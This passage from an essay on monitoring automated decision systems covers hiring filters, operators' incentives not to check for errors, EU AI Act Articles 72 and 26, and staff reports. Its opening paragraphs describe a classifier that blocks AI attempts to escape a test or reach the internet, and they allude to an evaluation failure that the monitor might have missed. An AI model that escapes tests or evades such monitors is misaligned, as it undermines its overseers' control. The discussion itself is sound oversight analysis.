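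Faster monitoring can prevent harm as well as discover it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) that looks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The false tip might not have triggered it, because that test was supposed to use real websites. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

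This was a company's own test, not a product used by a police department, and the failure was unusually easy to recognise once somebody read the transcript. A wrongful rejection of a job applicant would be harder to recognise because the log would contain only a CV and a low score. A language model could reread those CVs more cheaply than recruiters could, but it would have to make the same difficult judgement as the filter.

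### What operators gain from not looking

An employer with more qualified applicants than jobs loses little when its filter wrongly rejects one, because it can hire another. The error mostly harms the applicant, but the employer would have to cover the full cost of finding it. A bank has more reason to look for errors, because it loses business whenever it turns away a good borrower. This may be why lenders took an interest in reject inference. A health insurer, by contrast, may save money when it wrongly denies a claim and the patient never appeals.

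Checking for errors also creates evidence that could be used against the operator. If the employer finds that its filter wrongly rejects three times as many people over forty as younger people, an applicant's lawyer could ask for those findings. An employer that never checks has no findings to hand over, although it may have to defend its decision not to check. Rao and colleagues name organisational incentives and culture as a barrier to every kind of monitoring they studied.

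Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which sets out the post-market monitoring mentioned earlier, is meant to change these incentives. Developers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, and must plan how they will do it. Waiting for complaints would not satisfy that requirement. The data can come from operators or other sources, and the effort should match the system's risks.

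Article 72 does not require anyone to reread a random sample of rejections. A developer might propose to monitor drift, technical faults and feedback from recruiters, none of which would reveal how many good applicants its filter had rejected from the start. Regulators could ask for more when they examine the plan. Article 26 requires operators to follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system accordingly, so a developer could include random reviews in those instructions. But a developer that asked its customers to do two weeks of extra reading a year might lose sales to one that did not. Article 72 will also have little effect before the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

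Staff can partly make up for this by reporting problems their organisation has not tried to measure. A recruiter may meet an excellent candidate through a colleague's recommendation and discover that the filter had rejected her the month before. An engineer may know that a log search left out a category of files. Neither report would provide an error rate, but one credible report could justify 400 random reviews.

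Staff reports can help find errors only if they reach someone who can order reviews and has nothing to lose by doing so. If the manager who chose the filter also receives the reports about it, staff may expect to be ignored or punished. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, but may be less help to an employee who reports that nobody has ever reread the filter's rejections, because that may not be a breach.
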